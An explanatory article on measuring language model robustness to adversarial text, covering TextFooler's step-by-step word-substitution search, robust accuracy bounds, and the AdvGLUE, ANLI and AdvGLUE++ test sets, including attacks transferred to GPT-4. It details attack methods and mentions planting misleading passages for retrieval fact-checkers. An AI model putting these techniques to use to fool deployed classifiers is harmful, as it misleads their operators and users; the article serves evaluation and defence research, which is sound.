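# Fixed adversarial test sets and adaptive attacks as measures of language model robustness

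## How adversarial examples are made and what a robustness score means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. In language, the alteration may be a typo, a synonym, a rephrased clause or a stray web address at the end of a sentence. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" switched the label to positive, though no human reader would change their answer.

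Researchers collect such examples into test sets to measure robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its right answers under changes of this kind. A fixed test set contains adversarial examples that its builders made once and give unchanged to every model. Researchers made most of the fixed sets for language by attacking BERT and closely related models from 2018 and 2019, and people still use these sets to score models released years later. Researchers disagree about how much those scores mean. Some think fixed sets remain useful, while others would keep the format but rebuild the sets against newer open models. A third group trusts only adaptive attacks, which someone designs for, or searches against, the specific model being tested.

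### The models and the tasks

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first strong model that most of these attacks targeted. BERT is a neural network that reads a whole passage at once, using the words on both sides of each word. The Google team first trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the word pieces and having the network predict them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy for each task by adding an output layer and training on labelled data. Each resulting classifier takes a sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a probability for every possible label, which will be important below. The two published sizes have 110 million and 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

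Later generative models write text instead of choosing from a list of labels. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that one such model, GPT-3, could attempt many tasks without being retrained for each, given an instruction in the prompt or an instruction plus a few solved examples. Today's chat models work the same way, so an evaluator can give them the same test sentences that BERT received and ask for a label in words.

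The tasks themselves have changed less than the models. Most of them come from a collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled out of existing datasets:

- **Sentiment.** Given a sentence from a film review, decide whether it is positive or negative. The GLUE version is SST-2. Two other film-review datasets, MR (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews), pose the same question.
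- **Duplicate questions.** Given two questions from the website Quora, decide whether they mean the same thing (QQP).
- **Entailment.** Given a premise and a hypothesis, decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI and the older SNLI use all three labels. RTE merges the last two into "not entailment", and QNLI asks instead whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

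All of these have short inputs and a small set of allowed answers, so a program can immediately check whether an alteration changed the model's answer.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), is the best attack to use as an example. It is simple, and *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, still counts it among the standard baselines for word substitution. TextFooler doesn't need access to a model's internals, only to the label and probabilities the model returns for the text it is sent.

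It begins by finding out which words the model leans on. For each word $w$ in a sentence $X$ with correct label $Y$, the program deletes the word, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w)$$

Here $F_Y$ is the probability the model gives to $Y$. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then sorts the words from highest score to lowest and drops function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

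The program looks for synonyms for the words on the list, starting at the top. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Jin and colleagues took up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The program discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to compare the sentence before and after. It discards candidates that change the meaning too much.

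The program then runs the model under attack on every surviving version of the sentence. If any versions change the predicted label, the program keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and ends the search. If none do, it keeps the substitute that most lowered the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

One of the sentences that Jin and colleagues attacked is plainly negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The model was a small recurrent network that classifies sentiment, an older design than BERT. In the walk-through below, the first and last versions of the sentence are real, but the probabilities are invented to show the mechanism.

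Suppose the network initially assigns "negative" a probability of 97%. Deleting "estranged" lowers that to 62%, deleting "contrived" to 71%, "totally" to 80% and "situations" to 86%. The importance scores are therefore 0.35, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.11, and "estranged" ranks first. Suppose no synonym for it passes the filters. The program leaves it unchanged and moves on to "contrived", which has two candidates that pass. "Engineered" lowers the probability to 78% and "fabricated" lowers it to 88%, so the program chooses "engineered".

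| Substitution | Probability of "negative" afterwards |
|---|---|
| none | 0.97 |
| contrived → engineered | 0.78 |
| totally → fully | 0.63 |
| situations → circumstances | 0.44 |

The third change lowers the probability below one half, and the label flips to positive. The finished example reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The wording is slightly odd, but the review is still negative.

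Only the filters for synonyms, part of speech and sentence meaning don't depend on the network under attack. The network's outputs decide which words the program tries first, which substitute it keeps and when it stops. If "fabricated" did more damage than "engineered" to a second network, a search against that network would have chosen a different word at the first substitution and might have ended with a different sentence. The search also stops as soon as the label flips, at 0.44 in this case, so the example sits just over the first network's boundary, and nothing in the procedure pushes it over another network's.

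An experiment in the same paper gives some idea of how much the attack depends on these outputs. Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking step with a random choice of which words to alter, keeping the share of altered words the same. On the MR reviews, the full attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, while the random version cut it only to 68.3%. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 4.0% with the ranking and 59.2% without it. The experiment removed only part of the information, because the attack still used BERT's outputs to choose substitutes. The full attack ran BERT an average of 166 times for each MR sentence and 1,134 times for each of the much longer IMDB reviews. Evaluators can limit the number of runs, and this limit is called a query budget.

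The model that an attack uses in this way is the surrogate model, and the model whose robustness is being measured is the target model. In the experiments just described, they were the same model. With a fixed test set they usually differ. For example, the builders may have searched for examples against BERT, while the target is a model released later. The examples then have to transfer, meaning that those made against the surrogate must also make the target err.

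Transfer happens often enough that attackers can rely on it. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) studied it on images of handwritten digits and found that a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made against a logistic regression model. More than 94% of examples transferred between logistic regression models trained on separate portions of the data, but as few as 49% transferred between deep neural networks trained the same way.

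### Robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model answers correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. Jia and colleagues define it for text as the share of test inputs on which the model is right for every allowed alteration. Write $B(x)$ for the set of allowed versions of an input $x$, including $x$ itself. For a model $f$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$,

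$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

The term in brackets is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum takes the worst case for each input, so an input scores 0 if the model fails on even one of a million versions of it. The sum then averages these scores over all inputs. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the same quantity for images in terms of loss, as the average over the data of the largest loss near each input.

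Robust accuracy depends on which alterations are allowed. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's check on sentence meaning, which makes $B(x)$ larger, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, even though the model was the same. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which alterations were allowed.

Nobody can compute robustness directly from this definition for long texts because there are too many versions to check, so evaluators work with bounds. A sentence with ten replaceable words and five options for each has 5<sup>10</sup> versions, close to ten million. With the word lists that Jia and colleagues used, the IMDB reviews had a median of 10<sup>31</sup> versions and a maximum of 10<sup>271</sup>.

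An attack searches only a small part of $B(x)$, so it gives an upper bound on robustness. If it finds a failure, the input certainly counts as a zero. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same point about current image classifiers, whose measured robustness is an upper bound because stronger attacks may still be found.

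A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. If the correct label scores highest throughout the range, the model classifies every allowed version of the text correctly. This lower bound can be close to the upper bound from an attack or far below it. A convolutional network trained to raise its certified accuracy classified 75.0% of IMDB reviews correctly under attack, and the certificate guaranteed 74.2%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The same type of network trained on ordinary reviews plus randomly altered copies got 35.2% right under attack, but the certificate guaranteed only 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures.

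Those networks were small. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes interval methods as hard to adapt to transformers, the family that includes BERT and the later generative models. Most published robustness scores for language models therefore come with an upper bound but no lower bound. Many papers still call the accuracy under one attack "robust accuracy" without mentioning a bound.

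### Why a fixed score can only err upward

A score on transferred examples is an upper bound too, and the argument is short. Take any altered version $x_i'$ of each input, from whatever source, as long as it belongs to $B(x_i)$. If the target is right on every member of $B(x_i)$, it is right on $x_i'$ in particular. So the number of inputs on which it is right for $x_i'$ can't be smaller than the number on which it is right for everything:

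$$R(f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i') = y_i]$$

Accuracy on a set of adversarial examples is an upper bound on robust accuracy, regardless of who made the examples or which model they were made against. The bound holds whether the examples come from a search against the target model or against a seven-year-old surrogate. It also holds for the unaltered inputs, because a model that answers every version of an input correctly must answer the original correctly. Clean accuracy is therefore also an upper bound, and the loosest of these.

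Suppose a target model gets 95 of 100 unaltered sentences right. An attack on an older model produces one altered version of each sentence, and the target gets 85 of these right. When the same attack is run against the target itself, the target still gets only 35 of the sentences right, so its robust accuracy is at most 35%. The earlier score of 85% was correct for that set of altered sentences and was a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it was at least 50 points above the true value.

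The 35% is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better search might leave the target right on 20 sentences, or none. The inequality doesn't guarantee that a direct attack will give a lower score than transferred examples, because it only compares each score with robust accuracy. A weak direct attack could leave the target right on 90 sentences. An evaluator can tighten the bound by pooling the results and counting a sentence as survived only if the target passes every version anyone has tried. If the transferred examples had broken 3 of the 35 survivors, the bound falls to 32%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applies this principle in its leaderboard for image classifiers. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and also lists any lower figure from an outside evaluation.

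Some papers report the same results as an attack success rate, but they define it differently. In the example, the direct attack turned 60 right answers into wrong ones. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all the inputs, which gives 60%. Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial GLUE*, divide by only the inputs the model got right before the attack, which gives 60 out of 95, or 63%. The difference is small for an accurate model and grows as clean accuracy falls.

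Gaps as large as the one in the example do occur. On IMDB reviews, BERT had a clean accuracy of 90.9%, and running TextFooler directly against it lowered this to 13.6%. Jin and colleagues also tested BERT on two batches of altered reviews, each made by attacking a different older network, and it got 90.2% of one batch and 87.9% of the other right. Each batch contained only reviews that had fooled the network under attack. But the attack had lowered both networks' accuracy to 0.3% or less, so this selection can't have left out much, and it explains only a small part of the gap of about 75 points. On SNLI, where the altered hypotheses average eight words, the attacks transferred better. BERT scored 67.7% and 59.3% on the transferred examples, compared with 4.0% under direct attack.

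How far a transferred score overstates robustness depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are, which can't be determined from the score. Uesato and colleagues note that a model with no real robustness can score anywhere between zero and its clean accuracy on transferred examples. They call the gap between measured and true robustness "obscurity". They tested an image defence that had won a competition against more than 100 attacks made without access to it. The defence scored 75% on examples made against the undefended network, but 0% when they attacked the defended system directly.

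The inequality depends on two conditions, and real test sets can violate either. One is that the altered inputs must be valid, meaning that the recorded answer is still correct. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a running kid, where changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis changes the right answer from entailment to neutral. A target that correctly answers "neutral" is then marked wrong, so its score can fall below its robust accuracy.

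The score also bounds robust accuracy only on the inputs that were tested. Suppose a test set's builder starts with 100 sentences and keeps only the 20 whose altered versions fooled the surrogate. A target with a robust accuracy of 34% on all 100 might get 6 of those 20 right and score 30%, because the builder removed sentences that were easier to defend. That 30% is still an upper bound on the target's robust accuracy on the 20 sentences, but not on the original 100. This kind of selection is common. Wang and colleagues used it for the machine-made word substitutions in AdvGLUE, the fixed test set they built in *Adversarial GLUE*, keeping only those that fooled all of their surrogates.

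## The case for fixed test sets

A score on a fixed test set is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound may be loose. The argument for using such sets anyway is that many practical questions can be answered without measuring worst-case accuracy. Someone choosing between two models, or checking whether a training method helped, mostly needs a fair comparison on hard items with correct labels. AdvGLUE is a good test of this argument because Wang and colleagues took unusual care to make the items hard and the labels correct.

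### Building AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues started from labelled development data for five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They sampled 1,000 items from each large task and used all the items from the small ones. They count 14 attack methods. Ten alter sentences automatically, and the other four are collections of items that people wrote, some from templates.

Five of the automatic methods, including TextFooler, change individual words. TextBugger introduces typos, such as a space inside a word or a zero in place of the letter "o". BERT-ATTACK takes substitutes from BERT's predictions for a hidden word, SememePSO takes them from HowNet, a knowledge base of word meanings, and CompAttack combines these approaches. Three other methods rewrite the whole sentence, for example by paraphrasing it into a different grammatical form. The remaining two add a distraction to the unchanged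 sentence, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true".

Wang and colleagues made the word changes and the rewrites by attacking three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa (a stronger 2019 model of the same design) and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two. They then discarded word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words had changed. Counting changed words makes little sense for a paraphrase, so they filtered the rewrites with an automatic measure of similarity and kept the versions closest to the original.

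These two steps removed most of the candidates, which were altered inputs that had already fooled one surrogate model. Wang and colleagues report that around 60–80% were removed, but their own averages for the word-level attacks add up to slightly more, from 77% on RTE to 85% on QQP. Weak transfer was the more common reason for removal on every task. It alone eliminated between 41% and 64% of the candidates, even though the surrogates were all closely related models.

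Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then checked the remaining examples. To qualify, they had to get at least 85% of 20 ordinary GLUE items right. Of the 100 workers who tried out for each task, between 33 and 70 qualified. Five of them labelled each example, which was kept only if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one. In the end, between 5% and 10% of the word-level candidates remained.

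Wang and colleagues exempted 1,760 of the 4,978 items in the finished test set from all of these checks. These were the distractions and the human-written items, which they exempted because the labels were correct by construction or people had already verified them. So only about two-thirds of the items are guaranteed to have fooled all three surrogates. Wang and colleagues keep the test items on a server, where researchers submit a model and get back its scores. They also released a separate development set of 738 items.

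### The 2021 results

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested them on both GLUE and AdvGLUE. For BERT and RoBERTa, they trained new copies from different random starting points than the surrogates. The scores are averages over the five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
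| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

Excluding BERT, the models score within 3 points of each other on GLUE but differ by up to 19 points on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA has the best GLUE score and the second-worst AdvGLUE score. The AdvGLUE scores would therefore have given anyone choosing a model in 2021 information that the GLUE scores didn't.

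Wang and colleagues argue that the examples in AdvGLUE exploit weaknesses that models of different designs share. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which scored 8.5 points below RoBERTa even though RoBERTa was a surrogate and ELECTRA was not. They offer this result in response to the concern that a model could do well on AdvGLUE simply by making different mistakes from the surrogates.

The ELECTRA comparison is weaker than it looks. ELECTRA trails RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE, and is level or ahead on the other three tasks. Its scores on MNLI and RTE are also strangely low. It scored 23% on RTE and 15% and 20% on the two parts of MNLI, which is worse than guessing on both tasks.

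T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa provide better evidence. None of them was a surrogate, and all lost more than 30 points. Some of that loss comes from the 1,760 items that skipped the filters, but DeBERTa also got only 63–75% of the word-level items right, depending on the attack. The examples clearly transferred, at least among models of roughly the same generation, though they did more damage to the surrogates BERT and RoBERTa, which lost 52 and 41 points.

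### Comparing models on the same items

If every model answers the same items, a difference in scores can't come from one model getting easier items. When someone attacks each model separately, a model may score higher because it is more robust or because the search for attacks against it happened to go badly.

Shared items also make small differences easier to detect. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ items. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The scores differ by $(b-c)/n$, and the standard error of that difference is approximately

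$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the uncertainty. In an invented example, one model gets 600 of 1,000 items right and the other gets 570, with $b=70$ items that only the first gets right and $c=40$ that only the second does. The gap is 3 points and its standard error is about 1 point, so the gap is probably real. If each model had answered its own separate sample of 1,000 items, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a 3-point gap could easily be luck.

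Researchers still use fixed sets to compare versions of a model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines language models after low-rank compression, which replaces large tables of weights with smaller approximations. It measures robustness by subtracting accuracy on altered items from AdvGLUE++, a later set in the same format, from accuracy on the ordinary GLUE counterparts. The aim is to find out whether compression makes a model more fragile, so the change between versions matters more than the absolute score. But the comparison assumes that the fixed items overstate the robustness of both versions by about the same amount.

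A fixed set also lets researchers split the score by type of alteration, which can reveal changes that the average doesn't show. In 2021 Wang and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa trained with FreeLB, a method that adds small adversarial disturbances to the word vectors during training. Its average was 50.47, almost the same as ordinary RoBERTa's 50.21, but its accuracy rose from 38% to 67% on the template items about negation and the order of events, and fell from 57% to 53% on typos.

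Finally, a fixed set makes it easier to check other people's results. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason in writing before it answered entailment questions. It beat the best published results on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets. When they tried to reproduce the earlier record-holding method, whose code was not public, they got much lower scores, and the new model outscored their reproduction on all 11 sets. Since the items hadn't changed, they could at least rule out the test as the cause of the lower scores.

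### Labels and cost

Checking labels is expensive, but the expense is easier to justify for a test set that hundreds of people will reuse. At the pay rates Wang and colleagues list, five opinions on one candidate example cost between about 40 cents for a film-review sentence and $1 for an MNLI pair. They paid this for every candidate that reached the annotators, including those that failed the check. Anyone who attacks a new model directly gets new altered sentences that nobody has checked, and has to pay annotators again or trust the automatic filters.

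The difference in computation is even larger. Scoring a model on AdvGLUE takes 4,978 runs, one per item. TextFooler averaged 166 runs per film-review sentence against BERT. At that rate, attacking a new model on 4,978 sentences would take about 826,000 runs for just one of the 14 methods. A small research group can score almost any model on AdvGLUE and repeat the test after each change to the training. Attacking a large model behind a paid interface is much harder to afford.

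AdvGLUE's protection against cheating has become less practical, though. The hidden test set requires researchers to hand over their models, and companies that keep their models' weights private are unlikely to do that. Anyone else who wants to test such a model has to use the 738 public items. That is a small number, especially when split by task, and the items have been on the web since 2021, so developers may have collected them as training data.

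### Attackers without access

Fixed sets also represent a real kind of attacker. Many people who want to fool a model can't query it as often as they like, or at all, so they have to write their text using a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target. They would sensibly test candidates on several surrogates and send only those that fooled all of them, which is how Wang and colleagues filtered AdvGLUE. Accuracy on transferred examples directly estimates the target's robustness to this kind of attacker, as long as the attacker's methods and surrogates resemble those used to build the test.

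Some automated fact-checking systems retrieve passages from a collection and judge a claim against them, so an attacker can plant misleading passages for the system to find. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) tests a defence called GLAD against passages that a 12-billion-parameter open model wrote without any information about the defence. The paper calls this "the easier setting" and names an attacker who knows about GLAD as the most pressing thing to test next. Such an attacker could match the vocabulary of the genuine passages so that the planted ones no longer stand out.

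This argument supports fixed sets for systems that an attacker can't inspect or probe, but it is much weaker for a public chatbot, which anyone can question repeatedly. An attacker in 2026 would also have no reason to practise on BERT, because far stronger open models are free to download.

### ANLI and difficulty that lasts

A fixed set is of little use once every model gets nearly everything right. ANLI, a handwritten entailment set, has stayed difficult for longer than most. To build it, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave online workers a short passage and a label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. After each attempt the worker saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds. Two other people then checked each successful attempt, and a third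 broke ties.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play and left as the crowd chanted its name. The worker's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

In the first of three rounds, workers wrote items to fool BERT. Nie and colleagues added these items to the training data, trained a group of RoBERTa models and had workers try to fool those. They repeated the process for the third round, which added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides to those from Wikipedia. Workers found the later models harder to fool, and confirmed errors fell from 18% of the items they wrote in the first round to 8–9% in the other two. The three test sets contain 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items. Even after training on data from all three rounds, RoBERTa scored only 73.8%, 48.9%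 and 44.4% on them, compared with 33% for guessing.

ANLI items fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an altered version of an existing input. The worker wrote a new hypothesis, so there is no original to compare it with, and an ANLI score gives only a model's accuracy on some difficult questions.

Some fixed test sets have remained difficult while simpler ones have become easy. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. Among the models that scored at least 85% on ordinary test data for their task, the best score on Breaking NLI, a 2018 set of simple word substitutions, was 97.9%. The best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

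A year later Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six Llama and Mistral base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The largest had 405 billion parameters. The best reached 80–90% on some other inference sets, but none got above 70% on the third round of ANLI. To check whether leaked test items had inflated the scores, they also searched for eight-token sequences from the test in the training data of two models they had trained themselves. They found no sign of inflation. The check is largely inconclusive for ANLI, however, because almost every item shares some text with the training data, which left very few clean items for comparison.

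Scores from 2026 are similar for smaller models. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters on the third round of ANLI. Without any solved examples in the prompt, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 on macro-F1, a measure that weights the three labels equally. With examples, the best score was 66.84, from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do, and developers rarely report ANLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the major releases up to 2024, only GPT-3's included an inference score.

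ANLI can still reveal differences that easier sets miss. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, fine-tuned a small model to judge entailment from lists of extracted facts, without seeing the sentences. On SNLI it came within 1.9 points of an identical model that read the text. On ANLI the gap was 9 to 14 points, so someone who had tested only on SNLI would have concluded that the lists worked almost as well as the text.

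It is less clear that this lasting difficulty has much to do with robustness. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 items from each round by the inference they require. Of these, 58% on average needed outside facts or further reasoning, and 27% involved numbers, often dates and ages. Epoch AI's *Adversarial NLI*, a short description of the benchmark, likewise attributes the difficulty to world knowledge, careful reading and multi-step reasoning. A model could improve on all of these and remain just as easy to fool with a synonym or a typo. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled all three development sets by type of inference, so researchers can at least see which kinds of item a new model can handle.

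Nie and colleagues designed ANLI to last longer than earlier benchmarks, but they didn't expect any fixed set to last indefinitely. They presented their method as a way to keep collecting new rounds against the best model at the time, and wrote that they could always add another round if models mastered the first three.

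## The case for rebuilding test sets against newer models

Nie and colleagues planned to extend ANLI with new rounds against newer models, and researchers can do the same with machine-made examples. A regenerated test set is a fixed test set rebuilt by running the same attacks on newer surrogate models, so it keeps the advantages of a stored set. BERT is a poor surrogate for a chat model because it is much smaller, was trained on far less text and can only choose from a list of labels. Examples made with a surrogate more like the models people now use should transfer to those models more often, so the score should overstate their robustness by less.

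*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) put this idea into practice by testing the same target models on AdvGLUE, an older set with the same lead author, and on a new set.

### GPT-4 on the old set

*DecodingTrust* covers eight aspects of trustworthiness, from toxicity to privacy, in the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To test adversarial robustness, Wang and colleagues started with AdvGLUE, giving each model a short task description, the permitted answers and the altered text, with no solved examples. The table compares the results with the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard at the time. Each score is the average over six tasks, counting the two parts of MNLI separately.

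| Model | Unaltered originals | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's best | 92.66 | 65.77 | 26.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.14 | 67.37 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4 | 87.61 | 78.18 | 9.43 |

GPT-4 outperformed every entry on the leaderboard, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same as the best entry. Some of the old adversarial examples still changed GPT-4's answers. Replacing "experienced" with "skilled" flipped its answer on a sentiment item, and misspelling "unrelated" as "uernlated" flipped it on an entailment item. But on duplicate questions, GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the altered items (92.18%) than on the originals (91.87%).

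The drops may have been small because the GPT models were more robust, or because the examples came from attacks that had targeted a different kind of model. AdvGLUE scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, which warned the model that an adversary might have added typos or swapped synonyms. It barely changed GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's to 64.06%. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 gave an answer outside the permitted list for 9.8% of the altered inputs and 2.6% of the originals. BERT can't make this kind of mistake, so attacks designed for BERT don't test for it.

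### Building AdvGLUE++

Wang and colleagues built the new set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three open chat models. Alpaca-7B is Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on instruction data that GPT-3.5 generated. Vicuna-13B is a larger LLaMA fine-tuned on chatbot conversations that users shared online. StableVicuna-13B is Vicuna-13B with further training on human feedback.

AdvGLUE++ takes its source sentences from GLUE, as AdvGLUE did, but uses only word-level attacks: TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack. SemAttack looks for replacement words in the surrogate model's embedding space. It finds the best combination using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. This requires the model's weights, so anyone outside OpenAI had to run SemAttack on an open surrogate instead of GPT-4 itself.

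The attacks needed one change before they would work on chat models. TextFooler, for example, relies on the probability of each label, which BERT supplies directly. Alpaca instead gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in the text. Wang and colleagues therefore scored each label by the probability of the corresponding answer word. Write $T(x)$ for the prompt that contains the sentence $x$, and $v_y$ for the word that stands for label $y$, such as "negative". The attack then uses

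$$F_y(x) = P\big(v_y \mid T(x)\big)$$

where BERT's label probability used to be. If the answer word consists of several pieces, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, each given the ones before it.

Suppose a prompt contains a negative review, and the surrogate gives "negative" a probability of 0.60 and "positive" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. Deleting "estranged" lowers "negative" to 0.40, so "estranged" gets an importance score of 0.20. The search continues as before, and succeeds once "positive" becomes more probable than "negative". Here, though, the probabilities depend on the wording of the task description as well as on the review, so an example may stop working when someone rewords the prompt, even on the model it was made against.

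The attacks produced 11,484 items from Alpaca, 12,124 from Vicuna and 18,409 from StableVicuna. The total of 42,017 is more than eight times the size of AdvGLUE's test set, but many items are near-copies of each other. For example, StableVicuna's 7,734 QNLI items came from 1,000 source pairs. If each of the five attacks had produced one version per pair, there would be at most 5,000 items, so some attacks must have produced several versions of the same pair. The set therefore measures accuracy less precisely than 42,017 independent items would.

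The test set is still cheap to use. Wang and colleagues report that running all 42,017 items cost about $146 on GPT-4 and $8.40 on GPT-3.5, at 2023 prices.

### The drop on the new set

Both GPT models did much worse on AdvGLUE++ than on AdvGLUE:

| Examples made against | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-type models (AdvGLUE) | 78.18 | 67.37 |
| Alpaca-7B | 55.64 | 49.23 |
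| Vicuna-13B | 58.99 | 50.42 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 63.34 | 59.73 |

These averages aren't directly comparable, because AdvGLUE also contains rewritten sentences, added distractions and human-written items. For a fairer comparison, the next table gives success rates against GPT-4 for only the five word-level attacks that the two sets share.

| Attack | BERT-type | Alpaca | Vicuna | StableVicuna |
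|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 9.40 | 28.10 | 34.09 | 35.46 |
| TextFooler | 24.87 | 40.89 | 57.21 | 28.90 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 23.67 | 52.32 | 50.83 | 38.81 |
| SememePSO | 20.86 | 42.55 | 56.73 | 31.15 |
| SemAttack | 20.19 | 50.88 | 35.14 | 43.03 |
| Published average | 19.79 | 40.52 | 46.80 | 35.47 |

(The five Alpaca figures actually average 42.9%, so the published average is a little low.)

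Every attack succeeded more often with each of the newer surrogates than with the BERT-type ones, and the average success rate roughly doubled. This is the best evidence for rebuilding. Using only three freely available models as surrogates was enough to show that GPT-4 is much easier to fool with changed words than its AdvGLUE score had made it look.

### How much the newer surrogates explain

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, partly because it varies widely between tasks. GPT-4 scored between 77% and 85% on the new sentiment items, compared with 69.92% on AdvGLUE's, but its accuracy at detecting duplicate questions fell from 92.18% on AdvGLUE to 23.14% on the items made against Alpaca. Without the duplicate-question task, the gap between GPT-4's averages on AdvGLUE and on the Alpaca items shrinks from 22.5 points to 13.2.

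The most quoted number from this experiment, SemAttack's 89.2% success rate against GPT-4, also comes from the duplicate-question task alone. Wang and colleagues list it among the findings in the conference version of their paper, where they name the surrogate but not the task. The longer version specifies the task. On the first part of MNLI, the same attack with the same surrogate succeeded 34.11% of the time, and with Vicuna as the surrogate it succeeded on 13.96% of QNLI items.

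Other striking figures seem to rest on very few examples. BERT-ATTACK, run on Vicuna, succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5 on the second part of MNLI. In the same part of the results, TextBugger succeeded 38.46% of the time against GPT-4 and 76.92% against GPT-3.5, which are 5 and 10 out of 13. TextFooler's 76.47% and 88.24% are 13 and 15 out of 17. The published averages give these small groups the same weight as groups of hundreds or thousands.

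This weighting changes which surrogate looks best. Vicuna has the highest average success rate in the table above, but GPT-4's accuracy was lowest on the Alpaca items, and Wang and colleagues name Alpaca as the surrogate whose examples transfer best. The QNLI items made against Vicuna show how this can happen. GPT-4 got 76.4% of them right, an error rate of 23.6%, but the five attacks had an average success rate of 42.48%. Most of the items must have come from SemAttack, since every other attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. Under either weighting, the strongest surrogate wasn't clearly the best one. Alpaca is the smallest of the three, and StableVicuna, which had the most training, produced the examples that GPT-4 handled best.

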